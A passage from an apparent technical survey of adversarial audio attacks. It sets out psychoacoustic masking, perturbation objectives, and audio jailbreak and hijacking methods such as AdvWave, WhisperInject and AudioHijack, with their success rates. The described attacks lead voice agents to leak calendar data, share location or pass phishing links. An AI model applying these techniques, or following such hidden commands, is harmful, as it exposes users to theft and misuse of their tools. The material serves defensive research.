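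Such a filter would still miss commands with harmless wording. But a user who looked at an on-screen transcript in time could notice a command that nobody in the room had spoken.

Carlini and colleagues built their strongest command disguised as noise around the internal workings of the Sphinx speech recogniser, so another recogniser might have returned nothing. A safeguard that uses different software from the model could therefore miss a command that the model follows. However, comparing the two systems' outputs could reveal the attack if words appear in only one of them.

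Overlapping voices create another gap because a recogniser may transcribe only the user, while an audio-native model acts on both speakers. Liu and colleagues therefore propose separating the voices before transcribing them. In their demonstration on the Doubao phone, the user asked about the weather and a travel route while a hidden command had the phone share its live location and text the link to the attacker. The command contained no forbidden content, and a transcript of the user's voice alone would have looked normal.

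## Hiding a signal beneath louder sound

An attacker can hide a signal at audible frequencies by adding a perturbation to a normal recording, such as a sentence or a song, that changes what a machine transcribes. If the recording covers the perturbation well enough, listeners don't notice it. This method differs from ultrasonic commands, which people can't hear at all, and from commands disguised as noise, which people hear but don't understand.

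MP3 compression relies on the same limits of hearing, so attackers could reuse an existing model of which sounds people don't hear. The main attacks below date from 2018 to 2022 and targeted speech recognisers, not audio-native language models.

### What the ear misses

The absolute threshold of hearing is the level at which a listener just detects a pure tone in silence. It depends on the frequency $f$, and a standard approximation in decibels is

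$$Q(f) = 3.64\left(\tfrac{f}{1000}\right)^{-0.8} - 6.5\,e^{-0.6\left(\frac{f}{1000}-3.3\right)^2} + 10^{-3}\left(\tfrac{f}{1000}\right)^4$$

The formula gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz, −5 dB at 3,300 Hz and 66 dB at 16,000 Hz. In their 2000 review, *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, Painter and Spanias note that it represents a young listener with acute hearing.

Other sounds raise the threshold of hearing. Each place along the inner ear's basilar membrane responds most strongly to a narrow range of frequencies, called a critical band. These bands are about 100 Hz wide at low frequencies and roughly a fifth of their centre frequency above 500 Hz. A strong sound, the masker, can excite its part of the membrane so much that a weaker sound in the same band makes no noticeable difference.

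Noise masks other sounds better than a tone does. In experiments that Painter and Spanias describe, a band of noise at 80 dB hid a tone of up to 76 dB, but a tone at 80 dB hid noise only up to 56 dB. Masking also spreads into neighbouring frequency bands, further up than down.

A masker also covers sounds close to it in time. The ear needs 50 to 300 milliseconds to recover after a loud sound stops, and can miss quieter sounds during that time. The masker also covers sounds that come before it, but only in the last millisecond or two before it begins.

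### From one masker to a threshold

An MP3-style model cuts a recording into short frames and finds the strong peaks in each frame's spectrum. It calculates how much sound each peak hides at other frequencies, then adds these effects to the absolute threshold to get a masking threshold for each frame and frequency. An MP3 encoder saves space by storing the sound less precisely while trying to keep the errors below the masking threshold, and an attacker tries to keep a perturbation below the same threshold.

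The version that Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used for their attack is simple enough to work by hand. It measures frequency in Bark, where one Bark is the width of one critical band:

$$b(f) = 13\arctan(0.00076f) + 3.5\arctan\left[(f/7500)^2\right]$$

A masker of level $P$ at position $b_m$ hides sounds at a distance $\Delta$, in Bark, up to the level

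$$T = P - 6.025 - 0.275\,b_m + \begin{cases}27\Delta & \Delta\le 0\\ \left[-27+0.37\max(P-40,0)\right]\Delta & \Delta>0\end{cases}$$

The model then combines all the maskers with the threshold in quiet:

$$\theta = 10\log_{10}\left(10^{Q/10}+\sum_j 10^{T_j/10}\right)$$

Suppose a frame contains one masker, a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz (8.51 Bark). An attacker wants to add a 40 dB sound and can place it 200 Hz below or above the masker.

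| | Lower sound | Higher sound |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 800 Hz | 1,200 Hz |
| Distance from masker | −1.37 Bark | +1.19 Bark |
| Threshold in quiet | 4.2 dB | 2.7 dB |
| Threshold with the masker | 24.7 dB | 42.7 dB |
| A 40 dB sound is | audible, by 15.3 dB | hidden, by 2.7 dB |

The two sounds are equally strong and equally far from the masker in hertz, but the masker hides only the higher one. If the masker stopped, the higher sound would soon be 37 dB above the threshold and easy to hear.

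### Making a recogniser write another sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that a small perturbation could make a speech recogniser transcribe almost any recording as a sentence of their choice. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech with full access to its weights. In general form, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ to the recording $x$ that solves

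$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \max_n|\delta[n]|\le\epsilon$$

The first term keeps the change small, and $\ell$ is low when the recogniser assigns a high probability to the chosen transcript $t$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single sample.

DeepSpeech gives a probability for every character 50 times per second. A sentence can stretch over these frames in many ways, since a speaker may say it quickly or slowly, so the loss adds up the probabilities of all of them:

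$$\ell(x,t) = -\log\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(t)}\prod_i p_i(\pi_i)$$

Here $\Pi(t)$ contains every way of spreading $t$ over the frames, and $p_i(\pi_i)$ is the probability of the required character in frame $i$.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. The attack produced exactly the chosen text every time. On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 dB below the peak of the recording, or about a thirty-fifth of its amplitude. Making the recogniser transcribe clips of classical music as sentences took a louder perturbation, 20 dB below the music. Making it transcribe nothing was easiest, with a perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech.

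### Why waveform size misjudges audibility

Carlini and Wagner describe the altered recordings as over 99.9% similar to the originals. The figure presumably refers to energy, since −31 dB corresponds to 0.08% of the energy. But a perturbation's energy is a poor guide to whether people can hear it.

In the example above, a 30 dB sound at 800 Hz would still be audible, while the 40 dB sound at 1,200 Hz is hidden. A size limit between those two levels would allow the audible sound and forbid the hidden one. A cap on each sample also applies equally to loud vowels and silent pauses, so the attack tends to spread faint noise through the whole recording, which listeners can hear in the pauses.

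A numerically small change to a recording can still be audible. The samples in a 16-bit recording run up to about 32,768, yet *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on detecting these attacks, describes a maximum change of 500 as fairly perceptible. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) also notes that standard measures of waveform distance correlate poorly with what people hear.

### Hearing thresholds inside the optimisation

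Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, replaced the single limit on size with a limit for each frame $t$ and frequency $k$. If $S$ is the original spectrum and $M$ the altered one, they aimed for

$$20\log_{10}\frac{|S(t,k)-M(t,k)|}{\max|S|}\ \le\ H(t,k)+\lambda$$

where $H$ is the hearing threshold from an MP3 model and $\lambda$ is a tolerance that lets the change exceed it. At each step of the search, they calculated how changing each part of the spectrum would help the attack, then scaled that change by the room left beneath the limit. The attack therefore altered the sound mostly where listeners were least likely to notice. They also searched for the best moment in the recording to place each sound of the hidden sentence.

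They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that they trained on readings from the *Wall Street Journal*. The table gives results for speech with a fixed amount of computation. The word error rate compares Kaldi's output with the attacker's text, so a low figure means a successful attack. The signal-to-noise ratio covers successful attacks only, and a high figure means less added noise.

| Tolerance | Word error rate | Average excess over threshold | Signal-to-noise ratio |
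|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds used | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

Stricter thresholds made the attack harder. With no tolerance, Kaldi's output contained more errors than the attacker's text had words. In the last two rows, the attacks with no tolerance added about 1.7 times as much noise energy as those with 20 dB of tolerance, but less of it rose above the hearing threshold.

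With a longer search, the attack nearly always worked. The researchers paired 100 speech recordings and 100 pieces of music with random target sentences and tried three tolerances. In each set, between 91% and 98% of attempts produced exactly the target sentence, and the rate was lowest for music with no tolerance.

Two listening tests gave different impressions of how well the attack was hidden. In the first, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings over headphones in a soundproof room. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions, and none of them detected the hidden sentence. When they heard the perturbation alone, nobody recognised it as speech.

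The second test measured whether people could hear that a recording had been altered. Thirty listeners, three of whom the researchers later excluded, rated the quality of altered recordings against the original. Using the thresholds clearly improved the ratings, but listeners still usually rated the original higher, except with a birdsong recording, where the altered versions often scored about as well. The attack therefore hid the command completely but usually left some audible distortion.

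*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) later applied the same idea to software that removes noise from speech, with tolerances of up to 40 dB.

### Better concealment, and what rooms did to it

Qin and colleagues added the masking threshold directly to the objective:

$$\min_\delta\ \ell(x+\delta,\,t)+\alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max\{P_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

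$P_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation at frequency $k$, $\theta_x(k)$ is the recording's masking threshold and $K$ is the number of frequencies. The perturbation adds to the penalty only where it exceeds the threshold. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to perturbations that people add to recordings of their own voices to stop software from cloning them.

The target was Lingvo, a Google speech recogniser that was among the best of its time. The attack made Lingvo output the chosen sentence exactly for all 1,000 recordings, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

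The researchers recruited 80 people online for three listening tests and excluded three participants. Participants wore headphones and could replay the clips. Some judged whether a single clip contained noise. Others heard an original clip and an altered version, and either picked the more natural one or said whether the two were identical. For comparison, the researchers made attacks with Carlini and Wagner's method.

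Qin and colleagues then tried to make the attack survive playback in a room, where echoes blur the sound. They simulated many rooms and searched for a perturbation that worked on average across them:

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\ell\big((x+\delta)*r,\,t\big)\right]$$

Here $r$ describes the echoes of one simulated room, and $*$ applies them to the recording. The last two rows of the table show this version, with and without masking.

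| Recording | Listeners who heard noise | Preferred the original | Heard a difference from the original | Success in simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 66% | 82% | 76% | 0% |
| Masked | 23% | 66% | 24% | 0% |
| Built for rooms | 100% | 97% | 95% | 63% |
| Built for rooms and masked | 83% | 89% | 71% | 50% |

Masking worked very well when the audio was not played aloud in a room. Listeners reported noise in 23% of the masked recordings and 19% of the originals, a difference that chance could explain. When they heard the two versions side by side, they preferred the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the change was faint but not completely inaudible.

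Most of that concealment disappeared once the attack was made to work despite echoes. Listeners reported noise in 83% of the altered recordings, compared with 6% of the originals in the same round of tests. The 50% success rate may also be too high, because the researchers seem to have left out the 19% of attacks that masking made unreliable in rooms. If so, the rate for all the attacks would be about 40%.

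Qin and colleagues only simulated the rooms, and they say that their attack did not fully work over the air. Chen and colleagues later attacked audio-native models differently, by making the perturbation itself resemble reverberation.

### Masking without access to the model

In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2022) attacked recognisers without knowing their weights. Their method separates each frame into maskers and the weaker sounds they mask. It leaves the maskers unchanged and either raises the masked sounds to the masking threshold or deletes them. The simplest version alters every frame without querying the recogniser.

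Deleting the hidden sounds changed the transcript of 90% of recordings on DeepSpeech, 90% on Sphinx and 80% on Google's speech service, with word error rates from 38% to 50%. The recognisers apparently relied on these sounds, which people can't hear according to the masking model. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, say that masking attacks exploit this difference between human and machine hearing. They add that recognisers usually receive frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, while the human voice lies mostly between 300 and 5,000 Hz.

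The success rates make the attack look more threatening than it is, because Wu and Rajan counted any change to the transcript as a success, even one wrong word. The attacker couldn't choose what the recogniser wrote, so the method can disrupt a voice assistant but can't give it a specific command, such as unlocking a door.

Wu and Rajan also did not test their recordings on listeners. They used PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5, and treated scores above 3 as good. Recordings with the hidden sounds deleted from every frame averaged 3.13, surprisingly low for a change that should be inaudible. Either the masking model failed to predict some audible changes or PESQ lowered the score for changes that people wouldn't notice. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) compares automatic measures with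 people's ratings of altered music and argues for a measure that follows human hearing more closely.

### Compression, playback and other recognisers

The well-hidden attacks that put a chosen sentence into the transcript all needed the recogniser's weights and sent the file straight to the recogniser. *Hearing the Unspoken* points out that in real systems, microphones, rooms and compression also affect the audio. An attacker who alters live speech also can't know what sounds will come next.

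Compression is a particular problem for masked perturbations because encoders such as MP3 store sound least accurately where people are least likely to hear it. Schönherr and colleagues found that MP3 encoding distorted their hidden sentences but did not restore the original transcript. Carlini and Wagner made their attacks survive MP3 only by making the perturbation about 15 dB stronger, or 5.6 times the amplitude. Even a little random noise defeated their ordinary attacks.

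Making the attacks work through air was even harder. Carlini and Wagner's recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, and Schönherr and colleagues did not try playing theirs through air. Qin and colleagues mention another attack from 2018 that worked through air, but mainly for phrases of two or three words. In one case, its perturbation was stronger than the original recording.

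An attack on one recogniser may also fail on another. Wu and Rajan used Carlini and Wagner's method to make recordings that attack DeepSpeech, then played them to two other systems. The recordings caused at least one error in 77% of cases on Sphinx but only 33% on Google's service. These figures count any error, so the share that produced the attacker's sentence must have been lower, and may have been close to zero. This helps a defender who compares transcripts from two recognisers, because the attacker's sentence will often appear in only one.

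Attacks can transfer better if the attacker accepts a more obvious sound. In *Disappeared Command*, Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022) first made sounds that kept the essential features of a spoken command, then searched for music to cover them. They had no access to the commercial services they attacked, including those of Tencent and Baidu, but succeeded 81.57% of the time without music and 69.27% with it. Some recordings also worked through ordinary loudspeakers. Most volunteers couldn't make out the command clearly, even when they could adjust the volume, but they could hear the music.

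### Inaudible to whom?

Calculating a masking threshold requires assuming a listening level, but an attacker doesn't control the listener's volume. Painter and Spanias note that designers of audio compression have the same problem and assume a typical setting. Qin and colleagues set the strongest part of the recording to 96 dB in their calculations, and Schönherr and colleagues used 95 dB. Both are much louder than conversation, which is around 60 dB.

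The assumption matters because louder sounds spread their masking further up in frequency. In the earlier example, turning the volume down by 20 dB leaves the masker at 50 dB and the hidden sound at 20 dB. The masking threshold at 1,200 Hz falls by more than 20 dB, from 42.7 to 14.2 dB, so the hidden sound is now almost 6 dB above it and becomes audible. Turning the volume up hides this sound better, but it can expose faint noise in pauses, where only the absolute threshold hides it. Qin and colleagues left some margin for error by treating every masker as a tone, which hides less than noise does.

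Playback equipment can also make a hidden signal audible. A small loudspeaker that reproduces little bass may remove a low-frequency masker and leave the sound it covered. With two loudspeakers or headphones, the masker and the hidden sound may differ in phase between the ears. The brain can use that difference to separate them, which lowers the masking threshold by as much as 15 dB at low frequencies. Room noise helps the attacker by adding more maskers.

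Attention also affects whether listeners notice a hidden signal. The listeners in Qin and colleagues' study rarely noticed anything odd about a single masked clip, but they did better when they could compare it with the original. They also improved with practice, by about three percentage points between the first and second halves of the test. Expectations changed how they heard clean speech. They reported noise in 19% of the unaltered recordings in the first round but only 6% in the second, where many of the other clips were obviously noisy.

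All these results are averages, and Qin and colleagues did not record the listeners' ages or report individual scores. If a quarter of listeners always recognised the original and the rest guessed, the group would choose it 62.5% of the time, close to the 66% in the study. An attack that passes a test based on average scores could therefore still be obvious to some listeners.

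## Computed perturbations against audio-native models

To make a speech recogniser unlock a door, an attacker has to get one particular sentence into its transcript. With an audio-native model, the attacker has to steer the model's answer or action instead. The basic method is still Carlini and Wagner's search for a small perturbation, but the search is harder.

### From a fixed transcript to an open answer

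The attacker now picks an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens and tries to lower

$$\ell(x+\delta,\,c,\,y)=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P\big(y_j\mid x+\delta,\;c,\;y_{<j}\big)$$

Here $x+\delta$ is the altered recording, $y_{<j}$ is the part of the answer the model has already written, and $c$ is everything else the model receives, such as the user's question and the developer's instructions.

A spoken command has essentially one correct transcript, but a jailbreaker would accept thousands of different answers, and the model is far more likely to produce some than others. An attack that targets wording the model would never use may fail where a slightly different target would have worked. But the attacker may only need to control the opening of the answer, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue.

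The other input, $c$, is a problem mainly for third parties, who don't know what it will contain. They therefore need a single perturbation that works for questions they can't see in advance.

Discrete audio tokens also make perturbations harder to compute. A tiny change to the waveform usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the calculated effect on the answer is zero and the attacker can't tell which way to change the waveform. Models that take continuous vectors don't have this problem.

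### SpeechGuard

In *SpeechGuard* (May 2024), Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues attacked four models that they had built at Amazon by joining a speech encoder to the language models Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B. This was the easy case, because the models took continuous vectors as input and the attackers had the weights. The attacks used 180 harmful questions recorded by fifteen people, and always aimed to make the model begin its reply by agreeing and repeating the question.

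The attack succeeded on 93.4% to 97.0% of the recordings that each model had handled safely before. The perturbations' average energy was 62 to 68 dB below that of the speech, which means their amplitude was less than a thousandth of the speech's. With the speech at conversational volume, about 60 dB, the perturbations would be between −2 and −8 dB, around the limit of what a young listener can detect in silence. Peri and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need psychoacoustic methods.

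That holds only for files that go straight to the model. When the researchers added random noise 60 dB below the speech, the success rate fell to between 2.9% and 8.1%. Almost any microphone or room adds more noise than that.

The perturbations also transferred poorly. A recording made for one of the four models worked on another 0% to 19.5% of the time, although the models shared training data and much of their design. On SpeechGPT, a public model with discrete tokens, the perturbations succeeded 6.3% and 10.4% of the time, depending on the model they came from. Plain random noise succeeded 20.3% to 22.2% of the time, but it was tried three times on each recording. Three independent attempts with a 6.3% to 10.4% chance each would succeed at least once 18% to 28% of the time, so the perturbations may have been about as effective as noise.

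### AdvWave and the problem of discrete tokens

Kang, Xu and Li (2024), in *AdvWave*, found a way round the missing gradient by splitting the search in two. They first ignore the sound and look for a sequence of audio tokens that would make the model give the target answer. Then they look for a waveform that the tokenizer will turn into that sequence. If $f_j$ is the encoder's output for stretch $j$, $e_i$ is codebook entry $i$, and $I_j$ is the entry they want, the second search lowers

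$$\sum_j\max\Big(\lVert f_j-e_{I_j}\rVert^2-\min_{i\neq I_j}\lVert f_j-e_i\rVert^2+\alpha,\;0\Big)$$

The sum reaches zero when every stretch is closer to its intended entry than to any other by at least a margin $\alpha$. The published formula has a maximum in place of the inner minimum. This must be a mistake, because being closer to the intended entry than to the farthest one wouldn't make the tokenizer choose the intended entry.

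They also adapted the target answer to the model. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one of the same form, recorded how the model answered it, and used the structure of that answer as the target. SpeechGPT, for example, often repeats the question before answering, whereas Qwen2-Audio answers directly. On all three open models in the study, these targets worked better than the fixed target "Sure!"

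The perturbation is a burst of noise after the spoken request. A sound classifier guides the search so that the burst resembles a car horn, a barking dog or an air conditioner. Anyone nearby would still hear the request, and any transcript would contain it.

The table shows the percentage of AdvBench's 520 requests on which each attack succeeded, as judged by a language model. For comparison, the middle column shows the best result from three kinds of text jailbreak that Kang and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read aloud.

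| Model | Plain request | Best text jailbreak, read aloud | AdvWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 5.3 | 17.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5 | 72.3 | 88.4 |
| Llama-Omni | 52.3 | 54.6 | 75.1 |

Of the three models, only SpeechGPT uses discrete tokens and therefore needs the two-part search. It was also the hardest to attack. On Qwen2-Audio, a text jailbreak called AutoDAN accounted for most of the attack's success, and the computed sound added 16 points. Llama-Omni answered more than half of the requests without any attack.

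Kang and colleagues also report nearly perfect success against OpenAI's GPT-4o speech interface, but they used the repeated rewording that Yu and colleagues later adapted, not a perturbation. Few of the sounds computed on SpeechGPT worked against GPT-4o.

### AudioJailbreak and the sound after the question

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AudioJailbreak*, asked whether someone other than the user could carry out such an attack. Their "weak adversary" plays a sound after the user finishes speaking, without knowing in advance what the user will say or for how long. The sound has to work after many different requests, so the search averages over a set of them. It also averages over simulated room echoes, as Qin and colleagues did for speech recognisers.

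The researchers hid the purpose of the sound rather than the sound itself, either by speeding up the spoken instruction until it was hard to follow or by using music, sound effects or harmless speech that contained no instruction.

The tests covered ten open audio-native models, with access to the weights. When a separate sound was computed for each request, the weak adversary succeeded nearly every time, while an attacker who controlled the whole input succeeded at least 46% of the time, depending on the model. Surprisingly, the attacker with less control did better, perhaps because the user's harmless request makes the model less likely to refuse, or because the harmless start makes it easier to steer toward the target answer. Sounds that had to work across requests succeeded at least 76% of the time for the weak adversary and 87% for the attacker in full control. Since a universal sound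 is harder to make than a tailored one, the minimum of 87% probably comes from fewer models than the minimum of 46%.

The attack worked over the air 70% of the time for the weak adversary and 88% for the adversary with full control. Against GPT-4o-Audio, whose weights the researchers didn't have, the weak adversary succeeded 13% to 34% of the time, and the adversary with full control had little success.

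Chen, Song and colleagues also had a synthesiser read text jailbreaks aloud. On average, these succeeded only 9.1% of the time on audio-native models, against 42.7% on text models. Results vary widely between audio-native models, though, with AutoDAN succeeding 72.3% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 0.1% on SpeechGPT.

### A question about the weather

In SpeechGuard and AdvWave, the recording still contains the harmful request. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) presents WhisperInject, an attack that instead starts from a recording of "How's the weather today?" and alters the sound until the model gives harmful instructions on an unrelated subject.

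The attack requires access to the model's weights and has two stages. In the first, the attacker perturbs the features of a harmful spoken request and samples several answers from the model. A judge scores how harmful the answers are, and the attacker adjusts the perturbation towards the more harmful ones. The most harmful answer becomes the target. In the second stage, the attacker discards the request and perturbs the weather question until the model is likely to produce the target answer.

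Attacks succeeded more often when the target came from the model's own output. In a test with 23 requests from AdvBench, these attacks succeeded 87.0% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 69.6% on Phi-4-multimodal. When the targets were harmful answers written by another, uncensored model, the rates were 65.2% and 17.4%. The researchers didn't control for target length, which may explain part of the gap.

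The average success rate across five models on 100 JailbreakBench requests was 46.4%, 59.0% or 74.8%, depending on which of three automatic judges scored the answers. On the 23 AdvBench requests, it ranged from 70.5% to 80.9%.

Five people listened to 66 altered clips without being told what to expect, and identified the words correctly all 330 times. However, the clips contained only two different phrases, so the listeners had plenty of practice. The distortion may still have been noticeable, as the paper reporting the test acknowledges. The search could change each sample by up to a fifth of the maximum amplitude, about 13 times the change that the *WaveGuard* paper calls fairly perceptible. The clips averaged 0.70 on an automatic measure of intelligibility with a maximum of 1.

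This attack is the most direct way to defeat a check on the transcript, because an accurate transcript contains only a question about the weather. A filter that checks the model's answer could still catch it. A distorted clip might also produce a strange transcript that reveals the attack, but the researchers didn't run the clips through a speech recogniser to find out.

It is also unclear who would use the attack. The attacker already has the harmful answer by the end of the first stage, so someone who only wants information has no reason to go on to the second. The method would be more useful for making someone else's assistant produce harmful text, or for attacking a stronger model whose weights are secret, but the study tested neither use.

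Everyday processing of the file weakened the attack on some models but not others. These are success rates in percent on the 23 requests, where one request is worth about four points:

| Change to the altered file | Phi-4-multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 87.0 | 78.3 |
| MP3, 128 kbit/s | 69.6 | 26.1 | 34.8 |
| AAC, 128 kbit/s | 56.5 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
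| Resampling to 8,000 Hz | 43.5 | 13.0 | 17.4 |
| Noise 20 dB below the signal | 73.9 | 30.4 | 52.2 |

### AudioHijack

The most complete third-party attack is AudioHijack, which Chen and colleagues published in April 2026. The attacker alters a recording that the user will later ask about, which makes the model begin its answer with an instruction. In one test, the model wrote that it would list the user's calendar events and email them to a given address. It then did so, treating its own words as a request from the user.

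The search for the altered recording $\hat{x}$ balances three terms:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\;\mathbb{E}_c\big[\ell(\hat{x},\,c,\,y)\big]+\beta\,\max(\kappa-\bar{W},\,0)+\alpha\,\lVert\hat{x}-x*r_0\rVert$$

The first makes the target answer likely on average across many sample questions a user might ask. This averaging lets the attack work on questions the attacker has never seen.

The second term adds a penalty whenever $\bar{W}$, the average share of attention that the target answer gives to the altered recording, is below $\kappa$. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier part of a language model's input influences the next word. Chen and colleagues had noticed that when attacks failed, the user's question drew more attention than the recording. On Voxtral Mini, recordings computed for a single question worked on other questions 18% to 65% of the time. Training on many questions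 produced most of the improvement, raising this above 77%, and adding the attention term gained another 1 to 14 points.

The last term keeps the result close to $x*r_0$, the original recording as it would sound in a real room with echo pattern $r_0$. The attack cuts the recording into short pieces and gives each one a slightly different echo, starting from $r_0$. Because it alters the echo instead of adding noise, the changes follow the existing sound.

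For models with discrete tokens, AudioHijack avoids AdvWave's two separate searches. The model still receives one token for each stretch of sound, but the attacker calculates the gradient as if it had received a weighted mixture of all the codebook entries, with more weight on the nearer ones. This mixture changes slightly whenever the sound does, while the nearest entry can stay the same.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with ten target answers, each on 100 unseen questions. The targets ranged from refusing to help to passing on a phishing link. Average success rates for the different kinds of misbehaviour were between 84% and 94%. The paper's headline range of 79% to 96% also includes tests of tool use on three models, in which a web search the user hadn't asked for succeeded 96% of the time and the two-step theft of calendar entries 79%. Voxtral Mini lowered the 79% figure somewhat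 because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

SpeechGPT was again the exception, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. Its codebook has only 1,000 audio tokens, while the other two discrete models have more than 16,300. A small codebook gives the attacker fewer ways to adjust the input, but it also discards more of the speech.

The researchers then sent recordings that had worked on their own machines to three commercial agents:

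| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral AI) | Voxtral Small (Mistral AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses to help | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changes its persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For the first two agents, the researchers computed the recordings on the agents' published counterparts. For Voxtral Small, they reused the recordings made for Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a smaller language model. The recordings succeeded less often on Voxtral Small, especially for the link, which the agent had to reproduce exactly. All these figures cover only recordings that had already succeeded locally, so they overstate the chance that a new attempt would work. They are also little guide to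 products whose makers haven't released a closely related model, and Chen and colleagues describe transfer between model families as insufficient.

Longer recordings were somewhat harder to attack. When the attacker could alter only 15 seconds of audio, the success rate on Gemma 3n fell from 97% for a one-minute clip to 58% for a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

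The paper's title calls the attack imperceptible, but the evidence is signal measurements, with no listening test. For speech, the difference between AudioHijack's altered recording and its reference was about 29 dB below the signal, compared with 22 dB for the better of two conventional attacks. AudioHijack's reference was the original with echo already added, so the measurements show that the result resembles an echoing recording, but not that a person couldn't tell it from the clean original. Someone who downloads a video has probably never heard the original and might not find an echo suspicious, but a person who knows how their own meeting sounded could well notice it.

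### Where in the sound the attack acts

If a jailbreak depended on a narrow range of frequencies, a developer could filter that range out. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Qwen2-Audio in October. They used AdvWave-P, a variant of AdvWave that spreads a faint perturbation over the whole request. With AdvWave-P, the share of 520 AdvBench requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 0.8% to 76.7%.

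The researchers divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands and erased one at a time, leaving the speech unchanged. Erasing the highest band cut the attack's success rate from 76.7% to 5.4%, but this seems to reflect how much of the perturbation's energy the band held rather than its frequency. Each band's share of the energy predicted the ranking of the bands by effect, with a correlation of 0.95. When the researchers redrew the bands to hold equal energy, erasing any one of them left success between 7% and 16%.

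So the perturbation seems to work as a whole. In a smaller test with 50 requests, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with all eight bands and 28% with only seven. Weakening the entire perturbation to remove the same amount of energy hardly mattered, but this is a much gentler change. Erasing a band that holds an eighth of the energy changes the perturbation by 35% of its size, while turning the whole perturbation down to remove the same energy changes it by 6%. A fairer comparison erased scattered points that matched a band in number and energy. This did less damage than erasing the band, and the difference was mainly at low frequencies.

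Still, an attacker does not need the whole spectrum. When the researchers computed new perturbations limited to a random half or so of the time and frequency points, average success was 86% on 20 requests. Perturbations restricted to one or two bands reached at most 40%. A filter for one band might stop a recording made without the filter in mind, but an attacker who knew about the filter could probably work around it.

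When the researchers divided the spectrum into 16 bands of equal energy, erasing the band from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz reduced the success rate to 10%, the largest drop of any band. This result remains unexplained, and the researchers don't conclude that the range is special because they had no matched control at that resolution.

They also looked for the layer of the network at which the attack takes effect. For each request and band, they modelled the probability $p$ that erasing the band would break the attack:

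$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta\log E+\gamma D+u$$

$E$ is the energy in the band, $D$ is how far erasing the band moves the model's internal state at a given layer, and $u$ accounts for some requests being easier to protect than others. The coefficient $\gamma$ rose from 0.63 where the audio enters the language model to 0.93 at layer 30, so movement in the later layers was more closely associated with failure of the attack, even after controlling for energy.

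The later layers may reflect an outcome already determined earlier in the model rather than cause the jailbreak. Activation patching on 12 requests restored the attack only near the language model's input. The researchers found no causal layer, but they say the test couldn't detect effects that build up over several layers. Perturbations made for Qwen2-Audio failed on Llama-Omni, and vice versa.

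### Attacks on the speech tokenizer

A perturbation may transfer better if the attacker doesn't care what the model answers. In November, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked only the part of the system that turns sound into features. They use "tokenizer" broadly, for encoders with continuous output as well as discrete ones. Their attack, T-SemAttack, compares the features of the original and altered speech in several public encoders at once and makes them as different as possible:

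$$\min_\delta\;\sum_k\cos\big(f_k(x),\,f_k(x+\delta)\big)+\lambda\sum_{t,f}\max\big(P_\delta(t,f)-\theta_x(t,f),\,0\big)$$

The second term penalizes the perturbation wherever it rises above the masking threshold, the same kind of penalty that Qin and colleagues used. A third term, omitted here, limits the perturbation's overall size.

The attack can garble speech for a system without access to it or any knowledge of it. On English recordings, the attack raised the word error rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe from 2.2% to 46.1% and that of Qwen2-Audio from 3.0% to 97.3%. Random noise of similar strength raised GPT-4o-mini-transcribe's rate to only 6.7%. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate reached 81.3% on a Chinese dataset. When four audio-native models answered questions about altered recordings, the average quality score of their answers fell from 7.58 to 5.48.

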